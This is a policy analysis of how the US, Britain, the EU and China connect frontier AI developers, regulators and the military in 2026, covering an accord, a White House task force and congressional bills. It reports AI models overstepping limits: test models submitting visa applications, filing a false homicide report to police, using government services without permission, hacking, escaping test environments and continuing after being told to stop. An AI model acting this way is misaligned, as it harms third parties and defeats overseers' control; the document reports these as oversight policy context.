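The presidential memorandum of 5 June covers models that the armed forces and intelligence agencies use or want to use. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, it directs agencies to use several suppliers and ensure the systems are robust and controllable. The defence secretary must update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

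Agencies must also ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on. This addresses the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might switch off Claude during an operation, but it could also delay repairs. If a developer discovers a month after release that its model sometimes invents coordinates, it can correct the public version that afternoon but needs an official's approval to correct the military version. The Pentagon would have good reason to test the correction first, so the delay may be worth it if somebody has decided in advance who approves urgent changes.

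The memorandum replaced one President Biden signed in October 2024. Biden's version made the AI Safety Institute the main contact for developers who volunteered their models for testing, and assigned testing for nuclear dangers to the Energy Department. Neither arrangement appears in the White House's summary of the new memorandum.

### Is this licensing in practice?

Adam Conner, who called the arrangement de facto licensing in Lawfare, makes the argument more fully for the Center for American Progress. He argues that the system came from several steps that together let the president decide what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. Conner thinks OpenAI agreed to hold back GPT-5.6 because it had just seen the government force Anthropic's models off the market. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the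 same conclusion from the same two cases.

This pattern began before the order, in spring 2026, when Anthropic wanted to give more companies access to Mythos through Project Glasswing and the White House refused. Anthropic complied, though Zvi Mowshowitz doubts in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that the White House had any legal authority over the decision. The Atlantic Council reports that when the Commerce Department lifted its export controls, it announced that Anthropic had agreed to coordinate with the government on future models.

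A White House social media post, cited by the law firm King & Spalding, said the White House was not conducting oversight of AI models because such overreach would chill free speech and innovation. Officials have consistently called the framework voluntary. One told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". That official presumably meant to show restraint, but the remark also suggests that a company that declines to cooperate may lose its product.

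According to a commentary in Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have made the process compulsory without a statute, and courts would quickly block an attempt. The order cites no such statute. When Protect Democracy asked for records of the framework's legal authority, the government identified only a draft of the order itself. But a court can strike down a requirement only if somebody challenges it, and a company that agrees to a request has little to contest.

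The effect on leading developers in summer 2026 can fairly be called "licensing", since OpenAI had a finished product and waited for permission to sell it. But the label overstates what the government is known to have done. GPT-5.6 was delayed by 13 days, and Fable 5 was back within three weeks. Officials delayed these models and influenced who got them first, but did not permanently ban either. Both cases came before the framework was complete, so they are little evidence of how officials have applied it since. The clearest test of whether the label fits would be a leading developer releasing a covered model without taking part in the framework.

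In some ways the arrangement is worse for developers than a licensing law, which would normally set a published standard and let a company that failed it appeal. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a government that controls a company's access to revenue can extract concessions that have nothing to do with safety. Conner imagines officials approving one political party as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other. He has no evidence that this has happened, and he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But outsiders would find it hard to tell whether such decisions were politically motivated, because the rules and the partners' names are both secret.

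Some critics want the process to be compulsory. A second commentary in Just Security calls the benchmark "a sturdy foundation" but criticizes the administration's decision not to make reviews binding. Several bills in Congress would require them. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, had suggested vetting models like new drugs.

### What the cyber benchmark leaves out

The benchmark measures only cyber ability. A model that was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold, so the order's early-access process would not apply to it, even if it was good at helping someone make a pathogen, gave dangerous medical advice, or misidentified targets for the armed forces.

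Cyber ability is also different from a tendency to misbehave. In July, two OpenAI models carried out 17,600 hacking actions on the internet in five days, by Hugging Face's count. A benchmark could have shown that the models had this ability, but not necessarily that they would use it without being asked.

Those models were still in internal testing. The order's 30 days are counted back from the planned release to partners, but a model can cause harm inside its developer's own systems months before that. The developer may consult the government earlier but isn't required to.

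A model can also change after officials have seen it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* recommends combining any threshold with tests for other dangerous abilities, checks for significant changes after the original training, and incident reports. CAISI could do some of this under its own agreements, if developers sent it the changed models and it had enough staff to test them.

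## Does the White House task force unite the three parties' judgements?

The White House task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, only partly unites the judgements of developers, government and the military. President Trump announced it on 4 October 2026 to advise him on AI. It brings together the director of national intelligence, a senior Pentagon official and the heads of two civilian agencies, but developers are not members. In a separate accord with no legal force, six companies promised to monitor their own models and hire outside auditors. The task force has since agreed dates with those six and told all AI companies to report incidents. It has 120 days to report to the president and no announced role after that.

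### The accord of 29 September

Calls for limits on AI grew after the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. On 29 September Trump gave a lunch for AI executives at the White House, and six of them signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI, which Trump ordered agencies to adopt the same day.)

El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The White House now lists Musk's company as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

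The companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits, which the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises. First, technical controls monitor a model during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent it from hacking into other systems. Second, a team inside the company checks that these controls work and fixes any faults. Third, an independent external auditor assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the team and the auditor.

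Suppose a model in testing starts sending forms to a real website instead of a practice copy. The controls should raise an alarm and cut the connection. If they don't, the internal team should find out why. An auditor who had tried the same thing on purpose might have found the weakness earlier, and the directors would then have to make sure somebody repaired it.

Trump called these promises "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports. The accord has no penalties and at first had no deadlines. Its text leaves open the option of turning the promises into law, but only "over time". President Biden obtained similar voluntary commitments in 2023, when models were much weaker.

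Each company can choose its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government did not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, so six auditors could approve six quite different sets of controls. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, which might bring the methods closer together. But Crowell & Moring warn that such meetings could break competition law, and plaintiffs have already sued companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" AI development. California has passed laws creating a process to validate AI auditors, which might also make auditors' methods more alike, with less legal risk.

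None of the four layers covers what a customer may do with a model, so Anthropic could keep every promise in the accord and still have the same dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

### Who runs the task force

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. He is a lawyer who led the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, in Trump's first term. The force has three vice chairs. Emil Michael is the Pentagon under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic last winter and wrote the risk memo about the company. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law. Scott Kupor runs the government's personnel office and was previously a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to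 Andrew Ferguson*.

Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that Vice President JD Vance and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. David Sacks, Trump's previous AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. Its 120 days, counted from that day, end on 12 February 2027. The report to Trump has to cover AI's risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation.

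At the same meeting, the members asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, an existing panel, to study risk. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, lists the study's three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and "dual-use" applications (those with both peaceful and harmful uses); and "model control and accountability". The third is the most closely related to the summer's incidents, in which models did things nobody had asked them to do.

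The members also divided up the continuing work. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. Michael is responsible for building a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a White House account that the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

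### Twenty visa applications

The task force took up its first case before it had a charter. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 non-immigrant visa applications through a public form on the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. A department official said that staff had processed none of the applications and that the model had not compromised any department systems, as Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

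Anthropic's staff had found other incidents while reviewing transcripts of their tests. A different model had sent the Philadelphia police a made-up homicide report through their website for unsolved cases. Models had also tried to use property maps and other government services without permission or payment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

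The task force responded on 9 October in a statement first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). It told all AI companies to report such incidents and fix the causes, which it described as a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

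It is doubtful how mandatory the demand is. The statement named no penalties or means of enforcement. The reported charter also proposes examining whether the law should require developers to notify the government of security breaches, which suggests that officials were not relying on an existing federal duty. Developers may well comply anyway, because the Pentagon's and the Commerce Department's actions against Anthropic earlier in the year gave them reason to worry about refusing, even without stated penalties.

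A duty to report also can't help with incidents the developer hasn't noticed. The first visa application was submitted about five months before Anthropic told the State Department, and most of that delay seems to have been the time it took to find the problem. Better monitoring under the accord might have shortened it. Anthropic has since switched off some live web functions in its tests, restricted the models' internet access and added oversight.

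Choosing Michael to design the reporting system creates another difficulty, because Anthropic is still fighting the Pentagon in court over a designation that rests on his memo. Ferguson has opened an FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. A developer's lawyers would think carefully before sending a frank account of a new escape to a committee with Michael and Ferguson as vice chairs. A promise not to use a report against a company that files it promptly would encourage candour, but it might also protect a careless developer.

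The system will be more useful if the reports also reach agencies outside the Pentagon. CISA would need to know about a new kind of attack to warn hospitals and power companies, and CAISI could turn an unexpected failure into a test for other developers' models.

### The deadlines agreed on 3 December

Clayton, the three vice chairs and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, met the six signatories on 3 December. That evening the White House published dates for the accord's promises, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

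| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Give a team of its own staff the job of watching over model safety |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Announce how and when it will introduce its technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Bring in minimum standards that the controls must meet |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that it is keeping the accord |

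These commitments are still voluntary, and the last is only an aim. The first may change little, because many developers already have internal safety teams. Hiring an auditor within four weeks is more demanding, especially if all six companies need people with the same rare skills. But the companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

The board committees may therefore meet before they have an auditor's findings to discuss, and they could be reviewing standards that the company finished the same week. A January meeting could still establish who is responsible for what, but it would be poor evidence that the controls work. The task force's report is due less than two weeks later, so Clayton may have to judge self-policing before any audit has tested it.

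The meeting also produced something close to a joint assessment of the encryption weaknesses that AI companies had recently found. Members of the task force and the companies "reiterated the government's assessment" that the threat was not immediate and widespread (CNA, 2026). It is useful for the people who found the weaknesses and the people who must protect government secrets to give the public the same account. However, the wording suggests that officials made the assessment and the companies then endorsed it, which is easier than reaching one together.

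### Members, staff and powers

Companies can advise the task force and negotiate with it over the accord, but they do not help decide what it recommends. One advantage is that Clayton's group can recommend something every developer dislikes, whereas Reagan's telecommunications committee needed its companies' consensus. The disadvantage is that the members of Clayton's group have to judge models they did not build, using information the developers choose to give them.

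The military is well represented by Hegseth and Michael. The choice of civilian leaders is more surprising, since none of the four leaders comes from CISA or the Commerce Department, which tests models and controls their export. Clayton has a useful link to pre-release testing because the intelligence agencies he oversees include the NSA.

The task force started without a budget of its own, and its four leaders all have other large organisations to run. It has passed its main study of risk to the science advisers. It has not announced a permanent secretariat, which even Britain's purely advisory Committee of Imperial Defence had from 1904. Somebody will need to compare the companies' roadmaps in January and ask about the differences. Borrowed staff could do this for a few months, but they would then return to their agencies, taking their knowledge of the six companies with them.

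The task force's report will be advice to the president, who can ignore it. But its members keep the powers of their own offices. The FTC can investigate a company, and the Pentagon can stop buying from it. A developer may therefore agree to a task force request because of what one member could do separately. That can produce quick results, but it leaves companies unsure which requests they can safely decline.

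Officials who disagree can take the dispute directly to Trump. This access is valuable because Clayton cannot order the vice chairs to accept his view. Michael answers to Hegseth, and Ferguson and Kupor run agencies outside the intelligence services. When Hegseth's office and the NSA took different positions on Anthropic in spring 2026, a group that included both Clayton and Hegseth could have asked Trump which policy he wanted.

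A dispute between officials and a developer would be harder to settle. The task force has not announced a procedure for one, and Michael would be both a vice chair and a party to any new dispute with Anthropic. Clayton could try to mediate. If he failed, the two sides would face the same choice as in March, between negotiating further and going to court.

Work on the accord could reasonably continue after February, because the companies have promised to keep meeting and the reporting system will be little use if it closes after a few months. But no statute requires the task force to exist. Trump could extend it, replace it or let it lapse, and so could a later president.

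### Can the companies police themselves?

The administration's supporters can argue that the task force has acted quickly. It demanded incident reports the day after Anthropic informed the State Department, and it had dates from six companies just over nine weeks after they signed the accord. Congress is still considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that includes many of the same principles.

There is also a practical argument for self-policing. Developers understand their models best and can change a test or a safeguard the same day. The visa case partly supports this, because Anthropic's own reviewers found the applications and its engineers changed the tests. But Anthropic had also given its test models enough access to the live internet to submit the applications.

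Clayton developed the argument further in an interview that El Cronista cites, pointing to finance, where the SEC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, worked out risk models with the industry. Technical rules probably do improve when the people who must follow them help write them. But financial regulators have legal powers over banks, while Clayton's task force has none over AI developers.

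Kupor seems to accept that the companies' word is not enough. MeriTalk quotes him as saying on 12 October that the government would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". He suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and take enforcement action. He also thought existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility would help hold developers to account. These measures would be much stronger than the accord, but none of the five dates agreed in December concerns government checks. Liability law also usually applies after somebody has been harmed.

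Democrats in Congress have mostly objected to the initiative's lack of legal authority. Representative Lori Trahan said it had no durable strategy backed by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or just publicity. Senator Mark Warner was more welcoming. He praised Clayton's appointment in MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* as a sign of serious attention to AI, but said it was still unclear whether the new role includes setting safety standards or reviewing the most advanced models.

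Another worry is that the task force has to both promote American AI and protect people from it. Trump told it to ensure that the United States "continues to lead the World". When he first proposed it in September, he promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reports that he considers outpacing China and preserving AI's economic gains more important than addressing public concern.

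Someone has to weigh these aims against each other, and the president is the obvious person to do it. Any sensible adviser would raise Kupor's argument that slowing down would not stop America's adversaries. The problem arises earlier, while officials are still establishing the facts. If a test showed that the leading American model was unsafe, the people responsible for keeping America in the lead would have a reason to doubt the test or delay its publication. An independent evaluator could give the president the result before anyone had weighed it against the race with China.

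The audits could provide some of that independence, but their results go to the company. If an auditor found in March that a model already running on the Pentagon's networks could evade its controls, the auditor would, under the accord, tell the developer's board committee, which should get the fault fixed. The board might also have to tell the Pentagon, depending on the demand of 9 October and on whether officials count a failed audit as an incident.

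## How do Britain, the European Union and China connect developers with defence?

In Britain and the European Union, the officials who test or regulate frontier models have few formal ties to the armed forces that use them. Britain's civilian and military AI taskforces are separate and share no superior below the prime minister. The EU can take an unsafe model off the market, but its AI law does not apply to purely military use. In China the Communist Party leads both science policy and the army, though outsiders can't see how it weighs civilian and military judgements about a model.

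| | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | The prime minister, through two taskforces | The European Commission for models on the market; each member state for defence | The Communist Party, through central commissions |
| Do developers sit inside? | No, but they lend models to government testers voluntarily | Only as advisers | They contribute to safety research; their place in party bodies is unclear |
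| Who covers military use? | The Ministry of Defence | National defence ministries | Party and military bodies, but not the public AI rules |

### Testers and soldiers in Britain

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body founded in 2023, examines frontier models before and after release. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes roughly 100 staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, who had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. They tell the developer what they find, and the developer tries to fix the faults and reports back.

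AISI cannot stop a developer from releasing a model. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including some that might extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The peer wanted AISI to have a legal power to delay or prevent such launches. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the minister confirmed the tests but offered no new power. She thought each industry's existing regulators were best placed to judge the risks.

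Britain's armed forces mainly want to use AI sooner. On 10 June 2026 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, launched the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, or RAID. According to the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, the taskforce reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces, and is exempt from standard financial and procedural controls. Its first industrial partners include Rowden, a British engineering company, but the announcement names no frontier developer.

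RAID has four tasks: processing intelligence, mapping radio and other electromagnetic signals, planning operations and running swarms of drones. In *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week*, Sir Richard Knighton (2026) argued that the forces should accept greater risks where the opportunity is greater, and said that humans would remain accountable for any use of lethal force. The exemptions he listed are from rules on recruitment, contracts and spending, not from safety checks, but buying a model faster may leave less time to test it.

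Suppose AISI discovers that a model sometimes keeps working after a person tells it to stop. This would be a nuisance in an office but much more serious in Britain's Permanent Joint Headquarters, where Knighton wants groups of AI agents to help plan operations. AISI would tell the developer, but the published arrangements do not specify who would tell RAID or whether RAID would have to wait for a fix.

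The two sides have some links. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote that AISI was working with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm, on abilities with both civilian and military uses. In *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter dated 10 June, the leaders of the UK Ministry of Defence promised to "explore" with AISI a way to evaluate any model from any supplier for any task. Knighton also planned an advisory group of technical, ethical and operational experts, with support from the prime minister's AI adviser. The warning could be passed on through any of these links, but the ministry has promised only to explore joint testing, and the group would only advise.

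### Who joins the two assessments?

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and broke up the science and technology department, which had housed AISI. AISI and AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and Cabinet, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

Burnham also created a civilian AI Taskforce. Its chair, Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, reports directly to Burnham. Its staff answer to the Cabinet secretary and to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who now attends Cabinet. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* makes the taskforce responsible for the government's entire AI strategy, but emphasises growth and public services and does not mention the Ministry of Defence.

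These changes gave AISI a shorter route to the prime minister. Coleman and Lawrence write in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* that Ollie Ilott, one of AISI's founding directors, now runs the new taskforce. RAID's reports still go up through the head of the armed forces and the defence secretary. No one below Burnham therefore has authority over both AISI and RAID, and he is unlikely to have time to compare test results himself.

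The National Security Council, which the prime minister chairs, is the obvious place to bring the two assessments together. Unlike the old Committee of Imperial Defence, it has only ministers as listed members. The UK government's *List of Cabinet Committees and their membership* for May 2026 includes the defence secretary on the main council but not the technology secretary. The technology secretary sat on a separate digital committee without the defence secretary, and the two sat together only on the council's resilience committee. Burnham's reorganisation has made the list out of date, and other ministers can attend by invitation, but Narayan's place at Cabinet does not automatically bring a seat on the council.

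Emergency plans show a similar gap. On 12 October Narayan said that AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture and digital department would work out how to contain AI agents that get out of control. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* does not list the Ministry of Defence among these bodies, though an escaped agent could reach a military network or come from one.

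In IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty on developers. Such gaps are common. A World Internet Conference survey of 24 countries found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

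### The Office for Superintelligence

Policy Exchange, a London think tank, proposed a more independent arrangement in June 2025. Its Office for Superintelligence would be modelled on the Office for Budget Responsibility, the watchdog that forecasts Britain's public finances. According to City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department*, the office would give public bodies expert guidance and audit the government's preparations for advanced AI. A separate "superintelligence council" would bring together an AI minister from every department and write rolling five-year and ten-year plans. Narayan endorsed the Policy Exchange report before becoming AI minister.

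The council would routinely include a defence minister alongside the civilian ones. The office could also tell them things neither taskforce has much reason to admit, such as that the armed forces were relying on a model AISI distrusted. It would need access to military records to find this out. The budget watchdog has a legal right to government information, but its subject is mostly public. An AI watchdog would have to keep many of its defence findings secret, so it could not put public pressure on ministers in the same way.

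The proposal also excludes developers, because the council would consist of ministers. Burnham has adopted something like the stronger centre it recommends, with an AI minister at Cabinet, but not the independent auditor. AISI might do some of an auditor's work, but it now belongs to the same central office as the taskforce that carries out the AI strategy.

### Dependence on American decisions

Even if Britain reorganised all of this, it might still have no models to test, because most frontier developers are American. Even Google DeepMind, based in London, belongs to an American company.

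On 10 June, the day RAID began, the ministry promised in its letter to work with the US government on access to American frontier models. In a speech that day, Knighton cited the scores of Fable 5, which Anthropic had released the day before. Two days after the speech, Anthropic withdrew the model because of the American export controls. Coleman and Lawrence write that Britain lost access for three weeks and that the controls cut off even AISI, which had tested the model before release.

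A second interruption affected the testers more directly when Anthropic did not give AISI its new Mythos 5.1 model in early September. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported British fears that only Washington would review frontier AI. According to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

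Politico then reported that the White House's cyber office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed the report. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* gives the American explanation that the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models.

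That is reasonable for Washington to want, since a model that finds software flaws could expose American systems. But if the American review takes up all the time before release, AISI can't start testing until criminals also have access to the model. De Zoete pointed out that AISI had still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, so the interruption was not total.

In October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express reports in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that he also warned that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Narayan (2026) had told Parliament in January, in *Artificial Intelligence*, that the government gives no running commentary on which models it tests. Outsiders will therefore not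 always know if access stops again.

The armed forces have the same problem. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, told Parliament that the concentration of AI development overseas made it harder to combine the abilities Britain wants with "the assurance and freedom of action we need", according to George Allison of the UK Defence Journal. If a British headquarters used an American model on the developer's servers, an order like the one in June could cut off access within hours. A copy on Britain's own classified network might keep running, but the developer might not be able to send fixes.

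Britain could build its own model, which would be available in a crisis even if it were weaker than the American ones. In the Lords debate, Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, thought that the institute could lead a team to train one for millions of pounds rather than billions. The minister preferred to build strength in parts of the industry that other countries need, such as chips.

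Coleman and Lawrence suggest bargaining instead. Britain could offer American companies favourable terms for data centres in return for guaranteed access to their models. The companies would then have a reason to lobby Washington on Britain's behalf. This might persuade a reluctant company, but the American government can also make a company withhold its models, as it did in June when Anthropic had to withdraw its models from its own customers. AISI's skills may be a better bargaining tool, since CAISI, its American counterpart, has much less money and could use the help.

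### One model, two authorities in the EU

The European Commission has much stronger powers over developers than AISI has. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act of 2024 has allowed it to demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models, and order developers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These developers must test for dangers, reduce them, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents.

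The EU AI Act exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, which would have been very unlikely to let the Commission inspect their weapons.

A system here means a finished product, which may contain a general-purpose model. Suppose a developer sells a model to banks across Europe, and a French contractor builds the same model into a targeting tool that only the French army uses. The Commission supervises the model because it is on the civilian market. The targeting tool falls outside the Act, so the French defence ministry decides whether it is safe enough. If the contractor later also sells the tool to the police, the Act applies to it.

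If the Commission found that this model sometimes ignored orders to stop, it could make the developer withdraw the commercial version, but it could not make the army switch off the targeting tool. The developer would probably warn the army. If the army found a fault first, it might be less likely to warn others, because officers could classify the fault while the banks went on using the model. The Act does not create a joint body where the Commission and defence ministries could compare such findings.

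Developers can advise the Commission but do not share its powers. The Act gives industry seats on an advisory forum, and developers helped draft the 2025 code of practice, which describes how they can meet their duties. The code does not extend the Commission's authority to military use.

### China's party bodies and safety network

On paper, China comes closest to having a single authority over civilian and military AI. In 2023 the Communist Party created a Central Science and Technology Commission. The published plan made it responsible for national science strategy and for coordinating civilian and military technology, and made the science ministry its secretariat. In 2017 Xi Jinping became head of a separate party commission to promote "military-civil fusion", the policy of sharing technology and expertise between the armed forces and civilian companies and universities. Xi also chairs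 the commission that commands the army, so the civilian and military sides have a common superior.

Since 2023, China has required companies to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer the Chinese public generative AI that can influence public opinion. The rules do not cover AI that a developer has not offered to the public, so they would not apply to a model that only the army used.

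China has a network of safety researchers instead of one institute like AISI. Several universities, laboratories and state-linked research bodies formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in 2025. One member, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, has tested models in simulated computer systems and found that some exceeded their permissions or continued after humans told them to stop.

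The same institute helped lead the World Internet Conference report of November 2026, with Renmin University and a Cambridge researcher. Contributors came from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent, so some large developers take part in safety work. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two other leading developers, are not listed as contributors. The report does not cover military AI, and its conclusions do not represent any country's official position.

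Official documents show which party bodies may coordinate civilian and military technology. No public evidence shows whether those bodies compare developers' test results with the army's assessments, whether developers attend their meetings, or whether the army would have to act on a fault that the Beijing institute found. A common superior does not guarantee coordination, since the Kaiser commanded both the German army and navy and they still planned separately.

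It is also unclear whether a Chinese developer could refuse a military use, as Anthropic did. The army often would not need to ask, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models. The army could download one and run it on its own network without the developer knowing.

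## Who should sit on such a body, and who should decide?

Most American proposals would let a government official stop a dangerous model and give its developer no vote. They differ on who tests the models, how much say the intelligence agencies have, and whether developers need approval for every release. Other proposals would have companies and allied governments build the most advanced models together, or put that work under one government's control. In any of these designs, extra members add little if they all rely on the developer's own tests.

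### Three plans in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious plans for regulating frontier AI, none of which was yet law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
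|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Licensed private organisations | Independent private organisations | Government evaluators |
| How officials stop a model | Emergency order | Refusing the approval that every advanced model needs | Blocking its release, or an emergency order |

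Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest bill. It would make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties, and let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. SAFE is the only bill with a formal Republican sponsor, Maloy. Democrats take over Congress in January, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry.

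FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three. Trahan revised it in November but had published only a summary by late that month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so the July version is a better guide to how it would work. The largest developers would each hire a licensed private verifier. A verifier that decided a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary.

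*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article on an earlier draft, argues for private verifiers because the necessary tests do not exist yet and competing firms might invent them faster than one agency would. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that, with only about five frontier developers, government testers could be faster and more independent.

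The July version also gives the verifiers a judgement that is not really technical. Under the definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer has done enough about catastrophic risk when a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The verifier, a private firm, would therefore have to weigh, for example, faster medical research against a small chance of an epidemic. An engineer can help estimate both, but the public has a better claim to decide how much risk it will accept. Only the secretary could order a halt, but the verifier would usually decide whether the secretary heard about the danger.

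### Developers as members, witnesses or outsiders

Making AI developers full members would bring in the people who know the models best. A company that has helped reach a decision is also more likely to carry it out, which matters because the state does not own the models.

Speakers at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, have discussed going further by creating a self-regulatory organisation. American stockbrokers have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. It writes rules for its member firms, inspects the firms and can fine or expel them. The SEC approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. An AI version would constrain developers much more than the September accord does if membership were compulsory and a regulator could reject weak rules.

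The comparison is imperfect because the brokers' organisation has thousands of members and can expel one without much effect on the rest. With only five frontier developers, a ruling against one would greatly benefit the other four. If an OpenAI executive voted on the release of an Anthropic model, the executive would learn the model's weaknesses and planned release date, and OpenAI would gain from every week of delay. Excluding Anthropic from the vote because of its interest in the outcome would leave the decision to its rivals.

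Common rules can also create a conflict of interest, because large companies can afford to meet requirements that small ones cannot. A September paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warns of industry capture and "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Rep. Sara Jacobs says "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) cites social media as a case where Congress failed by leaving companies to regulate themselves.

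Keeping developers out altogether would protect the body's independence, but its members might not know what to ask. They could also misunderstand how a model works, as the Pentagon did with Claude.

Developers could instead appear as witnesses. They would have to answer questions and bring the engineers who ran the tests, and they could see a draft finding and reply to it before the final decision. They would have no vote on any model, their own or a rival's. Most of the benefit of their knowledge would remain, though they would still choose what to volunteer.

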